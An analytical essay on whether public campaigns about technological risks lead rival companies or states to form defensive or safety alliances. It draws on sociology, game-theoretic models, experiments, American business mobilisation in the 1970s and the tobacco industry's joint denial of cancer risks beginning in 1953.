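# Whether public campaigns about a technology's risks unite the companies and states they target

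## What it means for the targets of a campaign to unite

A risk campaign is an organised public effort to raise alarm about a technology. Such campaigns have opposed cigarettes, nuclear weapons, industrial chemicals, genetically modified crops and, in the last few years, advanced AI. Campaigners publish reports, march, sue and lobby, usually to make a company, industry or state (the campaign's target) change its conduct. The scientific findings and accidents they point to are separate from the campaign, since a finding may be published years before anyone campaigns on it.

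Most campaigns have several targets, and the targets are usually rivals. Cigarette companies compete for smokers and nuclear-armed states compete for military advantage, but a campaign gives such rivals a common problem. Campaigners worry that the publicity that wins over voters and legislators could also lead the targets to organise against them. The worry has some basis. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on joint action by competing firms, concludes that companies almost always get more out of legislators when they act together than when they act alone. A campaign that gains public support but unites the industry behind a common lobbying budget may end up further from its goal than when it started.

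Campaigners may also want their targets to unite. A company that would accept a costly safety measure may refuse to adopt it alone, for fear that a competitor will skip it and charge less. If all the competitors adopt it together, that fear largely goes away. So whether unity among the targets hurts a campaign depends on what they unite to do.

### Kinds of alliance and how to recognise them

The targets of a campaign form a closer alliance when they act together more than they did before it, whether through messages, money, lobbying, legal defence, votes or shared standards. Many industries have long had a trade association through which competing firms act together, often by lobbying. If the association keeps lobbying at its usual rate during a campaign, the industry may be united, but it has not become more united.

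In a defensive alliance, the targets act together to resist the campaign or the regulation it seeks. The Mining Association of Canada acted as one when it lobbied to prevent rules on the social performance of Canadian mining companies abroad. In a safety alliance, the targets bind one another to safer conduct. An example is Responsible Care, a programme of joint standards that the chemical industry set up after the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. An alliance can still count as a safety alliance if its members also want to ward off regulation, but failing to bind them counts against it. Some of the studies that Buchanan and colleagues reviewed found that industry self-regulation improved performance only slightly, and one line of research treats it as largely symbolic. Whether a scheme binds its members depends partly on who monitors them and what happens to those that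 fall short.

A closer alliance has several observable signs. Companies may found a joint body, pay into a common fund, sign the same statement, agree on a standard, or merge. States may vote together or issue joint declarations. Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. A company that pays millions of dollars into a fund it does not control has given something up, whereas signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice. Mergers are probably the weakest evidence, because companies merge for many commercial reasons.

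A joint body can also make its members look more united than they are. Buchanan and colleagues distinguish joint action that reflects the interests of all the participating firms more or less equally from joint action that a few large firms, or the governing association itself, control. In the second case, a statement in the name of "the industry" may be weak evidence of what the smaller members think. Firms can also be more united than they look, because executives sit on one another's boards and belong to the same clubs, and they can coordinate through these ties without founding anything an outsider would notice.

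Targets can respond to a campaign in ways other than uniting. One may defect by breaking with the others' common position, for instance by endorsing a bill that its trade association opposes. One may make a separate concession, independently giving the campaigners part of what they ask for. Such a concession is not a defection if the industry never had a common position. The targets may also carry on as before. This may be the usual result, but it is easy to overlook because it leaves few records and few historians study it.

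### The conflict-cohesion hypothesis

Benard and Doan (2011) use the title of their paper, *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis*, as the name for the claim that conflict with an outsider makes a group more united. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, trace the idea back more than a century to the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what makes peace inside".

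The German sociologist Georg Simmel proposed a mechanism by which conflict unites a group. According to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, he argued that a group at peace can leave its parts a good deal of autonomy and tolerate members who disagree. When a struggle breaks out, the group has to concentrate its energies under a central authority. Disagreement now threatens the unity on which its strength depends, so dissenting members must either fall into line or leave. A small group in particular may gain strength by expelling them, even though it loses numbers. Simmel's examples were the influence of wars on the growth of nations and that of heretics on the Catholic Church. He also held that a common opponent often creates unity where none existed.

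On Simmel's account, a dissenter's departure can be part of how the remaining members of a group unite. If one company leaves an industry coalition and the others then pool more money than before, recording only the departure would omit evidence that the remaining companies have become more united.

In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, the sociologist Lewis Coser (1956) turned Simmel's remarks into a set of propositions. He agreed that groups in continued struggle tolerate only limited departures from unity, but added that they tend to suppress internal quarrels and may split if one breaks out anyway. Outside pressure can thus hold a group together for years and make the eventual break worse. Coser also described looser groups, whose members bring only some of their interests to the group and have many separate disputes that cut across one another, so that no single dispute divides the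 whole group in two.

An industry looks more like this looser group than like a nation at war. In the same year, two companies may sue each other over a patent, buy components from each other and lobby together for a tax credit. A campaign may well unite them on the one matter it concerns and leave their other relations unchanged. Coser thought that conflict with some parties produces coalitions with others, including between parties that were previously hostile. But he also pointed out that people fighting over a specific demand can drop the fight if they prefer another way of getting what they want. A company that can satisfy its critics cheaply has such an alternative, which is one reason to expect separate concessions from some targets instead of an alliance among all of them.

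Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed the evidence from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science on whether conflict produces cohesion. He concluded that the hypothesis is "not uniformly true", although it is easy to illustrate and writers often assume it. Whether it holds depends on other facts about the group and the threat.

A study of violence against staff at an Israeli hospital, *Did the events following the COVID-19 outbreak influence the incidents of violence*, cites two conditions from earlier research that must hold for a threat to unite a group. The members must agree that they form a group worth preserving, and they must perceive the threat as aimed at the whole group. The hospital study is not a definitive source and did not test the conditions on companies or states, but they are plausible and carry over fairly easily. Firms that already share a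 trade association have a group to preserve, but firms that have never worked together may not think of themselves as one. A campaign against a whole technology threatens every firm that sells it, whereas a campaign against one notorious company may give its competitors an opportunity.

It seems reasonable to add a third condition, that the members expect joint effort to help them. Companies can hope to defeat a bill by lobbying together, but lobbying cannot change a laboratory result, although they can pay jointly to cast doubt on it.

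Weisel and Zultan cite studies in which volunteering and blood donation rose during wars or after terror attacks. But *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, which reports field experiments in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian riots, found that the riots reduced all types of cooperation, including cooperation within people's own communities. The samples were small and the result is not conclusive, but it does show that danger does not automatically increase solidarity, even among people who share a neighbourhood and a religion.

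All of this research is about people, and much of it is about their feelings. Benard and Doan list emotional bonds, stereotypes of outsiders and willingness to sacrifice oneself among the things that conflict between groups affects. A corporation has no such feelings, and its directors answer to shareholders who would not welcome self-sacrifice. The hypothesis could still hold for corporations, since *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) derives a version of it from self-interest alone. But evidence about blood donors only weakly supports a claim about oil companies or governments, and research on companies themselves deserves more weight.

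### What companies do under pressure

Buchanan and colleagues wrote the broadest review of that research. They use "business collective action" to mean competitors working together to define and promote a common interest. They searched 14 journals for work published between 1981 and 2023 and screened 8,238 articles by hand, keeping the 99 empirical studies in which collective action played an important role. Of those, 55 were about the United States.

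Companies can unite in response to a regulatory threat, such as a new law, a mandate or stricter enforcement. Australian mining companies, for example, used the mass media together to counter and postpone a new tax. Pressure from campaigning organisations, the media, customers or employees can also unite companies. From the early 1990s, a public health movement led by the World Health Organization pressed the alcohol industry over the harm from drinking. Alcohol companies responded by founding joint bodies devoted to that issue, including Drinkaware, a British trust that the industry funded. Campaigning can even bring different industries together. In the United States, businesses began to organise across industries in the 1970s because executives believed business had lost power to the social movements of the 1960s.

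Firms under either sort of pressure usually lobby together or regulate themselves together, by setting common standards and monitoring compliance. The most common trigger for joint political activity is regulatory pressure from the state, whereas studies of self-regulation more often start from an accident, a crisis or a social movement. But government pressure can also lead to self-regulation. American defence contractors, for example, drew up a joint ethics initiative after the Reagan administration recommended that they adopt ethics programmes.

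Firms may also do both at once. While the Mining Association of Canada was lobbying against rules for its members' operations abroad, it also developed its own standards scheme, Towards Sustainable Mining. Some scholars have called such behaviour "strategic schizophrenia". Buchanan and colleagues see no contradiction in it, because both activities help an industry keep control of its own operations. If they are right, a safety alliance and a defensive alliance will often involve the same companies and the same trade association, and the useful question is how much of each there is. A scheme that changes how members run their mines has some value to campaigners even if its sponsors hoped it would prevent legislation.

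The reviewers chose 99 studies in which firms did act together, which was sensible given that collective action was their subject. But if campaigners put pressure on a hundred industries and only ten united, a review of this kind would include only those ten. It can show what sort of pressure tends to precede joint action and what form the action takes, but not how often pressure fails to produce any. We would need to know that before claiming that campaigns generally unite their targets.

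### Separating the campaign from what came with it

Even when an alliance follows a campaign, the campaign may not be the cause, because alarm, evidence, accidents and draft laws tend to arrive together. Several studies in the review, for example, attribute Responsible Care to campaigning organisations' scrutiny of the chemical industry after the Bhopal disaster. But the disaster would have frightened chemical executives, insurers and legislators even without a campaign, and it also gave campaigners a much larger audience.

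If legislators introduced a bill because campaigners persuaded them to, an industry that unites against the bill is reacting indirectly to the campaign, so it would be wrong to subtract the bill's effect before estimating the campaign's. The bill is a rival explanation only if legislators would have introduced it anyway. Companies also have commercial reasons to unite. Buchanan and colleagues describe large American corporations that acted together against a wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s, and they note that firms in young industries often cooperate on standards because no regulator has yet set any. A new industry body in a young and controversial field may therefore have formed for reasons unrelated to the controversy.

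Three checks help with these problems: the timing of events, what the targets said in private, and how similar targets behaved under less pressure.

Timing is the simplest check to apply. If companies had already agreed to found a joint body before the campaign began, the campaign did not cause it. If the body appeared after an accident but before anyone had organised a protest, the accident is the more likely cause. Timing is more useful for ruling causes out than for establishing them, because other events in the same year could also explain the result. It can also mislead when companies act in anticipation, as when an industry hires lobbyists in autumn because it expects a campaign the following spring.

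Private statements can show which threat the targets had in mind. Minutes of meetings, internal memoranda, diplomatic cables and testimony under oath are more useful than press releases, because a company that has just announced a safety programme has good reason to present it as its own idea rather than a response to critics. If the minutes record a long discussion of a pending bill and no mention of the protesters, that counts against the campaign as a direct cause, though the campaign may still have prompted the bill. Such records are scarce. The best evidence comes from industries where courts forced some companies to disclose them, and these industries may not be typical.

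The remaining check is to compare two countries where the scientific evidence is the same but campaigners press an industry hard in one and hardly at all in the other. If companies unite to the same degree in both, the campaign was probably not needed. If they unite only where campaigners pressed hard, the case that the campaign united them is much stronger, although campaigners may have picked a country where companies were already starting to unite. A good comparison is not always available. The campaign to ban nuclear weapons, for example, targets all nine nuclear-armed states, so there is no untargeted one to compare them with.

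## When a shared threat unites a group and when it divides it

When campaigners threaten an industry, each company has to decide how much to pay towards a defence that will also protect its competitors. If lobbying defeats a bill, companies that paid nothing escape it too. Each company therefore has a reason to let others pay, even when all of them want the bill to fail. A theory of how a threat unites firms that care only about their own profits has to explain how they overcome this problem.

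*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) sorts game theorists' explanations of these effects into four groups. The first assumes that a common enemy makes each member's effort more critical to the outcome. The second consists of experiments on how people behave when their group competes with others. The third treats the allies as a coalition in a contest, and the fourth formalises the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The first is the most useful for understanding companies, because it does not require them to feel loyalty to each other. De Jaegher and Hoyer developed it in a simple model.

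### Free-riding and the weakest point

The model has two players who share a resource worth V to each. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to spend C on defenses. An attack then hits one of the two. If that player has defenses, both keep the resource; otherwise, both lose it.

In one version the attack comes from nature, like a flood or an accident, and is equally likely to hit either player. One player's defence therefore saves the resource half the time, so it is worth V/2 to each player whatever the other does. The group's total protection is the sum of the players' separate efforts. De Jaegher and Hoyer assume that C is more than V/2 but less than V. Each player then does better by not defending, although both would be better off if both defended, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

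In the other version, the attacker is an intelligent enemy who can see who has contributed to the defence and strikes someone who has not. One member who hasn't contributed is enough for the group to lose everything, so the group's protection equals its smallest contribution. If the other player has contributed, holding back saves C but loses V, so contributing is better. If the other player has not, contributing wastes C. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both contribute or neither does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

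The figures in the table below are illustrative and do not come from De Jaegher and Hoyer's paper. Two firms can each spend 3 on defence. In the sum case, each firm's spending is worth 2 to itself and 2 to the other. In the weakest-point case, defence is worth 4 to each firm, but only if both spend.

| | Defence equals the sum of efforts | Defence equals the smallest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms spend | 1 each | 1 each |
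| Only one firm spends | −1 for the firm that spends, 2 for the other | −3 for the firm that spends, 0 for the other |
| Neither firm spends | 0 each | 0 each |

If both firms spend on defence, each gets a payoff of 1, whether protection depends on their total spending or on the firm that spends least. But when it depends on the total, a firm that expects the other to spend can get 2 by keeping its money, so the alliance breaks down. When it depends on the firm that spends least, keeping its money would leave that same firm with 0, so it has no reason to leave the alliance.

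An alliance that would be stable once formed may still never form. In the weakest-point case, a firm that spends gains 1 if the other firm also spends and loses 3 if it does not, so spending is worthwhile only if the firm is more than 75% sure that the other will spend. With ten firms deciding independently, each needs all nine others to spend, so it would have to think each of them about 97% likely to do so. De Jaegher and Hoyer point out that coordination often fails in laboratory versions of such games, though far from always.

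A trade association can help by collecting pledges that fall due only when every firm has signed, so that no firm risks paying alone. In the weakest-point case this may be enough, because a firm that expects the others to pay wants to pay as well. In the sum case the association would also need a way to punish firms that break their pledges, since each firm gains by breaking its pledge once the others have paid.

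Many joint efforts by companies are closer to the sum case. A lobbying fund is still large if nine out of ten companies contribute. Other efforts depend heavily on the least reliable member. De Jaegher and Hoyer's business example is a price cartel, which an investigator can expose by auditing the one firm that kept careless records. An industry that publicly denies any risk from its product is in a similar position, because one company's admission can discredit all the others, as can one company's accident if the public judges the whole industry by its worst member. The model therefore predicts a stronger alliance around a common denial or a shared legal defence than around an advertising budget.

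### When an enemy does not help

In the model, the attacker would do better knowing less about who is defended. It always strikes the undefended player, and this punishment for failing to contribute makes the players cooperate and defeat the attack. If the attacker could commit to choosing victims at random, the players would go back to free-riding. De Jaegher and Hoyer suggest that a competition authority could make such a commitment by paying its staff only for random audits. Campaigners who always target the least prepared company may similarly be giving every company a reason to prepare. They would find it hard to choose targets at random, though, because an attacker who can see an easy victim has a strong incentive to strike it.

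The result also depends on defence being expensive. Suppose defence costs only 1 instead of 3. Against a random attack, each firm would now defend itself whatever the other did, because its own measures are worth 2 to it. Against an intelligent attacker, a firm that defends alone still gets no benefit. The two firms may therefore both stay undefended, even though both would have defended themselves against a random attack. De Jaegher and Hoyer compare this to neighbours who would each install a cheap fire alarm against accidental fires, but not against an arsonist who picks a house without one.

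When the attack is random, free-riding can also get worse as the group grows. In a group of n players, a measure that protects something worth V is worth only V/n to the player who takes it. If V is 4 and the measure costs 0.5, it is worth taking for each of two firms, who get 2 from it, but not for each of ten, who get 0.4. This is one reason to expect a concentrated industry to defend itself more readily than one with hundreds of small producers.

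Whether a threat unites a group also depends on whether its members are defending something they share. A burglar alarm protects one house and may send the burglar next door. If every household buys one for that reason, they may all end up worse off than if nobody had. Companies can likewise respond to the same threat without forming an alliance, when each improves its own image so that campaigners will target a competitor instead.

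Cooperation can nevertheless spread from one problem to another. Players may not know, or may not bother to work out, whether they face an intelligent enemy or an ordinary free-riding problem. De Jaegher and Hoyer show that they can then cooperate in both cases if the free-riding problem is not too likely. With the figures in the table, its probability must be below one half. Leaders therefore have a motive to describe every difficulty as the work of an enemy. De Jaegher and Hoyer have governments in mind, but the director of a trade association who wants members to pay their dues has a similar motive.

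### Two ways to break the alliance

The worked example also shows how an alliance can break up. Suppose one of the two firms has developed a substitute for the product under attack, so that a successful defence is worth only 2 to it instead of 4. Even if both firms spend, it now loses 1, so it will not contribute. The other firm then stops spending as well, because defence in the weakest-point case needs both firms. The firm with the substitute need not agree with the campaigners about anything to withdraw, since switching costs it less than fighting.

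Campaigners can produce the same result by rewarding a firm that stays out of the joint defence. The reward might be public praise, a large contract from a sympathetic customer, or a promise to leave the firm alone. In the example, it only has to be worth more than 1, the firm's gain from a successful defence after paying its share, rather than the 4 that the defence is worth before costs. Rewards can therefore break up an expensive defence more easily than a cheap one.

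A campaign that offers a smaller reward for standing apart can still weaken an alliance before it persuades any firm to leave. If the reward is worth 0.5, joint defence is still stable, but each firm now has to be 87.5% sure that the other will spend, instead of 75%, before it does the same.

The departure of one member does far more damage in the weakest-point case than in the sum case. If one of ten equal contributors leaves a lobbying fund, the fund loses a tenth of its money. If one of ten companies admits what the other nine deny, the shared denial may collapse. Companies in the weakest-point case want to stay together because they depend on every member, but for the same reason an industry that looks united may fall apart when a single company leaves.

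### Large firms and small ones

The two firms so far have been the same size, but in a 2019 extension of the theory, developed mainly for animals that hunt or defend territory together, one player can gain much more from cooperation than the other. The extension measures adversity by how much the second player's effort adds compared with the first player's. When effort is burdensome, greater adversity makes cooperation possible between similar players, as in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model, but destroys existing cooperation between very different ones.

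The earlier figures can illustrate why. A full defence is worth 8 to the two firms together. Suppose that a large firm now gets 7.2 of this and a small firm gets 0.8, and that each can still spend 3. In the sum case, one firm's spending produces half of the full value. The large firm gets 3.6 from its own spending, so it pays even if the small firm doesn't, and the small firm benefits for free. If the threat becomes so severe that defence works only when both firms spend, the small firm would have to pay 3 for something worth 0.8 to it, so it refuses. The large firm then has no reason to pay either, and the industry is left undefended.

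When contributing takes little effort, the effect of adversity reverses again. If the effort is only 0.5, the small firm still leaves the work to the large one in the sum case, because its own contribution would be worth only 0.4 to it. If a more severe threat raises that value to 0.6, the small firm joins in, even though the large firm would still be willing to act alone. A more serious threat can therefore bring small firms into an alliance when they only have to sign a letter, but keep them out when they have to help finance a legal battle.

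A large firm may be able to solve the problem by paying the small firm's costs. In the example, it could cover both firms' costs and still come out 1.2 ahead. De Jaegher and Hoyer cite a related result by Kovenock and Roberson, in which a richer player facing a common enemy gives resources to a poorer one and both are better off. When a few large companies pay for most of a trade association's work, this may be a sign that they need the small companies as well as dominating them.

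These models are extremely simple. Players can choose only between full effort and none, and the models leave out the contracts and long histories that companies have with one another. They are most useful for showing what to look for in real cases, such as whether the defence depends on its weakest member and whether anyone has an easy way out. These are more specific versions of the conditions that Stein drew from the older research.

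### What experiments add

In the models, players respond only to incentives. Experiments suggest that people also respond to how someone describes a threat, even when the incentives stay the same.

Weisel and Zultan discuss a game in which members of a three-person group choose between keeping money and contributing it to the group. In one version, contributions also harm a rival group, but each player's incentive to contribute is the same in both versions. When Bornstein and Ben-Yossef ran the experiment in 1994, conflict with a rival group raised the cooperation rate from 27.2% to 54.7%. Weisel and Zultan later repeated the comparison with two sets of instructions. In one, players read that the outcome was a contest between the two groups' total contributions. Conflict had a small effect overall, but it raised contributions from 33% to 55% among players with a cooperative disposition. In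 the other, players read how each contribution by a member of the rival group would reduce their own earnings, and conflict reduced cooperation from 61% to 31%.

Weisel and Zultan conclude that people help their group when they see a threat to it, but look after themselves when they see a threat to themselves personally. This fits the condition from older research that members must see a threat as aimed at the whole group. Weisel and Zultan also cite research on real firms by Tilcsik and Marquis, who found that small disasters increased local firms' charitable spending and major disasters reduced it. This is only limited evidence, because giving to charity is very different from forming a defensive alliance.

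Another experiment that Weisel and Zultan mention tested whether people cooperate more against human rivals than against impersonal dangers. The researchers put 120 people from the University of Guelph community in Canada into 40 groups of three, and each group played 20 rounds. In every round, each participant received 50 or 80 laboratory dollars, depending on rank, and could contribute any part of this to a common fund. The computer multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the three. Each round also carried a random risk that the group would fail and lose its earnings from that round and the one before. Every dollar in the fund reduced this risk by half a percentage point.

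The instructions asked all participants to imagine that they owned a business together. Half of the groups read that rival firms might drive the business to failure, and the other half read that it might run out of money in an uncertain economy. Fewer than 6% of the words differed, and the rules and payoffs were identical. Participants who read about rivals contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money than the others (p = 0.029). The gap seemed to narrow as the danger grew, though the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.057). Participants who thought failure very likely contributed about the same in both conditions.

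This is a modest effect from a small sample, and an earlier experiment that set groups a fixed target found no difference between social and non-social versions. The Canadian researchers also did not include a condition without any threat, so their main comparison shows only that one kind of threat had more effect than another. The participants were strangers who could not talk to each other, whereas executives of competing firms can talk, often know each other, and answer to boards that ask what an alliance will cost. However, a company may have much more to lose than a participant who took home about 22 Canadian dollars. The experiment suggests that a human opponent can increase cooperation a little beyond what incentives explain, but it seems unreasonable to expect an effect of the same size among firms.

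The researchers also let participants pay to make the danger look larger or smaller to the rest of their group. On average, participants exaggerated it. When the threat came from rivals, high-ranking participants spent slightly more of their money on exaggeration than low-ranking ones did. This supports the suspicion that leaders benefit from an enemy, and it suggests that a trade association's warnings to its own members may overstate how serious a campaign was.

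### Whether united business wins

A campaign may succeed even if it unites its targets. According to *Power without Efficacy* (Mizruchi, 2007), a well-known version of the idea that unity brings power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that a powerful group needs both resources and unity. Business usually has the resources, so if resources and unity were enough, campaigners would have good reason to fear an alliance among the companies they target.

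In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith tested this idea on American lawmaking in the decades after the Second World War. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, a national federation of businesses, to find out what business wanted. Smith examined well over two thousand issues, according to Woll (2019) in the journal American Affairs. He identified those on which business was united, which included tax rates, air pollution and product liability, and compared their outcomes in Congress with public opinion. He found that united business lost its legislative battles unless the public supported it.

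Smith's explanation is that the issues that unite business also attract the most attention. The media cover them heavily, labour unions and public interest groups organise against business, and voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. On a narrow technical question, a single company may face no organised opposition and get what it wants unnoticed. Smith thought business might have too much power in two ways, through this quiet influence and through its ability to change public opinion, particularly by way of the think tanks it funded more generously from the 1970s.

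Companies may unite because they are already in trouble, so Smith's finding does not show that unity makes business lose. The finding is also consistent with the conclusion of Buchanan and colleagues that companies almost always get more by acting together than alone. Smith compared different issues, while that conclusion compares what companies get on an issue by acting together with what they would have got on the same issue alone. A united industry may lose a fight over air pollution and still get a weaker law than it would have faced if divided.

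The evidence also has some weaknesses. Wilson (2001), in a review of *American Business and Political Power*, praised Smith's care in defining and measuring unity but thought the argument relied too heavily on some of the statistics. His main doubts concerned other parts of the book, such as the claim that a weak economy does not push politicians towards business, which rests on the absence of a statistical relationship. He also thought the link between think tanks and public opinion could easily be spurious. Official positions can also hide disagreement. National business organisations opposed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans that Congress passed in 1965, while their members were deeply divided over it.

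*The Universe of Organized Interests*, a textbook chapter, summarises work by Gilens and Page, who found, in contrast to Smith, that ordinary citizens' preferences had little or no influence on American policy. Elites and organised interests had a large influence, and their opposition made a policy change extremely unlikely. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, but they may be partly compatible if the public matters mainly on a few prominent issues, which would have little effect on an average across many. Even so, campaigners should probably not assume from Smith's results that public support will be enough to beat a united industry.

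### The mobilisation of the 1970s

American business in the 1970s is perhaps the best-known example of a business community that united under pressure and then won. But during the 1956 election campaign, Time's *There Is More Talk Than Action* described businessmen as deeply averse to political activity, except where a policy directly affected their own industry. Most executives avoided openly supporting a party for fear of offending customers, shareholders or officials.

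By the early 1970s American companies had more to worry about. Congress and President Nixon had created the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration despite opposition from many leading corporations. Foreign competition was growing, and the energy crisis of 1973 brought on a recession. In 1971 the corporate lawyer Lewis Powell wrote a confidential memo to the Chamber of Commerce about what he considered an attack on free enterprise. Financial History (2017) describes the memo as expressing a growing demand for business to organise politically. It reflected a widespread belief that hostile forces, including universities and public-interest law firms, were waging a cultural assault on business.

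Waterhouse's *Reviving the Voice of Business*, which draws on the archives of employers' associations, found that business leaders mobilised because they felt besieged, but first had to deal with persistent disagreements about business's role in society. They also founded the Business Roundtable, whose members were the chief executives of large corporations. Mizruchi contrasts it with the older Committee for Economic Development, which had included academics and even some labour leaders and claimed to seek policies in the national interest. The Roundtable admitted only businesspeople and openly served business interests.

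The mobilisation had considerable success. Business lobbying defeated a labour law reform that unions had thought almost certain to pass under President Carter, and in 1978 it blocked the creation of a federal consumer protection agency. Enforcement of environmental and workplace rules became much weaker under President Reagan. These victories are consistent with Smith's account if public opinion had moved towards business by then, and he thought business-funded think tanks had helped to move it.

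The archives and the Powell memo suggest that business leaders had campaigners and critics partly in mind. But campaigners were not the only reason business united. The new regulators were themselves a threat, and companies with falling profits would have had reason to resist regulation and wage demands even without protests.

Business did not become a single body either. In 1976 the Chamber and the National Association of Manufacturers announced a plan to merge, but the manufacturers' board voted it down to protect its members' particular interests. Some companies were slow to organise even with a great deal at stake. Wilson's review describes a study by Suarez of drug companies that had large tax breaks for operating in Puerto Rico. They failed to mobilise fully in the 1970s and lost part of the benefit, but defended it much more effectively in 1986 and 1993. Suarez argues that they had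 to learn from experience how to protect themselves. If she is right, the absence of an alliance in the first year or two of a campaign is weak evidence that none will form.

### Whether victory dissolved the alliance

Mizruchi thinks that business's success against the government and unions in the 1970s undid the unity that had produced it. In the decades after the war, he argues in a 2007 draft and a later book, an active government and strong unions forced the leaders of large corporations to compromise and to think about business as a whole. Large commercial banks also helped, because they lent to every industry and could mediate between industries. Once business had weakened the government and the unions, its leaders had less need to act together, and companies pursued their own interests.

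He illustrates the change with the Roundtable's behaviour over taxes. In 1983, faced with a record federal deficit, it proposed delaying the last part of a popular tax cut, although this may have run against its members' interests. Two decades later, when President George W. Bush's tax cuts contributed to another large deficit, the Roundtable complained about the deficit but did not call for higher taxes. Another sign was that many companies came to Washington to ask for amendments to the Tax Reform Act of 1986 that would benefit them individually.

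If Mizruchi is right, the conflict-cohesion hypothesis also works in reverse, and defeating an opponent leaves an industry less united. But several other things changed at the same time. A wave of hostile takeovers made chief executives worry about keeping their jobs, and companies found ways to borrow without going through the banks. Woll notes that corporate leaders used to meet in bank boardrooms, and that they later spent less and less time meeting each other and coordinating political strategy. Mizruchi considers the decline of the banks largely inadvertent. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fragmentation came from defeating an opponent and how much from changes in finance that would have happened anyway.

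Business leaders were politically divided in the early 1990s. According to Fortune (1995), the three big American carmakers supported President Clinton's health care plan, which would have used public money to pay the medical bills of their early retirees. This resembles the outside reward in the worked example, since the carmakers stood to gain something that most other firms did not. The Chamber also sat out the fight against Clinton's 1993 tax increases, which angered Republican leaders. But The American Prospect reports that both the Chamber and the Roundtable backed away from an early consensus in favour of health care reform.

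Wilson's review describes research by Cathie Jo Martin that may help to explain why they did. Martin interviewed corporate executives and found considerable support for national health insurance and other social reforms. But small businesses were more hostile, and they had greater influence in umbrella organisations such as the Chamber. When the Chamber agreed to a compromise, it also risked losing members to rival associations that would call it a betrayal. Wilson suggests that the executives Martin interviewed may have been more liberal than their bosses. Even so, Martin's account suggests that competition between associations can make a hard line easier to agree on than a concession, which would be an obstacle to any safety alliance that has to go through them.

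Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, rejects Mizruchi's account of both periods. He argues that corporations never reached a real settlement with labour after the war, because they never stopped trying to get rid of unions. In his view, common interests and common opponents, including unions, held business together. Corporate leaders also met socially, and they financed and directed a network of foundations, think tanks and policy-discussion groups in which they worked out common positions. Most of this survived the 1980s, so Domhoff argues that business has been at least as united and powerful since 1980 as before. As evidence, he points to the decline of unions, the growing concentration of income and the success of business in obtaining lower taxes and freer trade.

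These are better measures of success than of unity. If unions are weak and legislators sympathetic, companies may get lower taxes without cooperating much. Mizruchi's evidence has a different weakness, because he looks mainly for joint action on broad social problems such as inequality and the federal deficit. A business community could give up on those problems and still unite quickly against a bill that threatened its profits. Mizruchi acknowledges that companies still joined coalitions occasionally, and he agrees that they rarely fought each other directly. Settling the disagreement would require comparing what companies contributed to joint political work before and after their victories, with separate comparisons for attempts to solve public problems and attempts to block regulation.

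## Cigarette makers and the cancer reports, 1953 to 1998

American cigarette companies used to compete over health. In 1943 Philip Morris told smokers that they were safer with its brand, and in 1946 Brown & Williamson claimed that no other leading cigarette was safer than its Raleigh. But in January 1954 both companies and their main competitors signed a newspaper advertisement saying they believed their products were harmless. Most of them jointly denied the harm for more than forty years. We know more about this alliance than about most others because whistleblowers and lawsuits later exposed the companies' files.

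### How the companies came together

After the Second World War, scientists outside the industry began to study smoking and lung cancer in detail. Jeffrey Harris, an economist and physician whom the US government paid to testify in its later lawsuit against cigarette companies, recounts this history in *Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D*. In 1950, medical journals published four studies that found high rates of smoking among lung cancer patients. The popular press soon reported the findings, and in December 1952 Reader's Digest ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". That same month, the British researchers Richard Doll and A. B. Hill, who had compared 1,300 lung cancer patients with an equal number of matched subjects, concluded that the association was real. A year later, the American researchers Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham published an influential experiment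 on mice.

In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought the heads of the biggest companies together at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December, while PBS's *A Council of War* dates it to 15 December. According to PBS, the chief executives of all but one of the major companies attended, because they feared that two studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer could threaten the industry's existence. The absent company was Liggett & Myers, later the Liggett Group.

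The executives hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In a memo of 15 December, the firm recorded their demand for a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In a second memo, of 24 December, it described the link to cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing could stop people from taking an interest in their health. The firm's president, John Hill, advised against relying on denial. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he reasoned that the public would see a denial as self-interested, so the companies would do better to demand more research and present the question as a scientific controversy.

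The companies also agreed to stop competing over health. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), quoted a planning memo in which Hill & Knowlton recorded the terms. No manufacturer would suggest to the public that its cigarettes were less risky than the others, or claim that a special filter or better selection of tobacco made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

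On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. *TIRC Announced*, an archived copy of the text, lists 14 sponsors, including manufacturers and associations of tobacco growers and auction warehouses. The sponsors said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to cooperate closely with public health officials. They also announced a jointly funded body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct its research, and scientists with no interest in the cigarette industry would advise it.

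The committee did not bind any company to make or sell cigarettes differently, though it looked like a safety alliance. Hill & Knowlton ran it from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. In 1959 the committee's scientific director listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Tobacco Tactics reports that the industry disclosed more than $300 million in research funding through the committee over about forty years, and that the spending was useful publicity. The companies could cite the sums and say that the link between smoking and cancer remained unproven.

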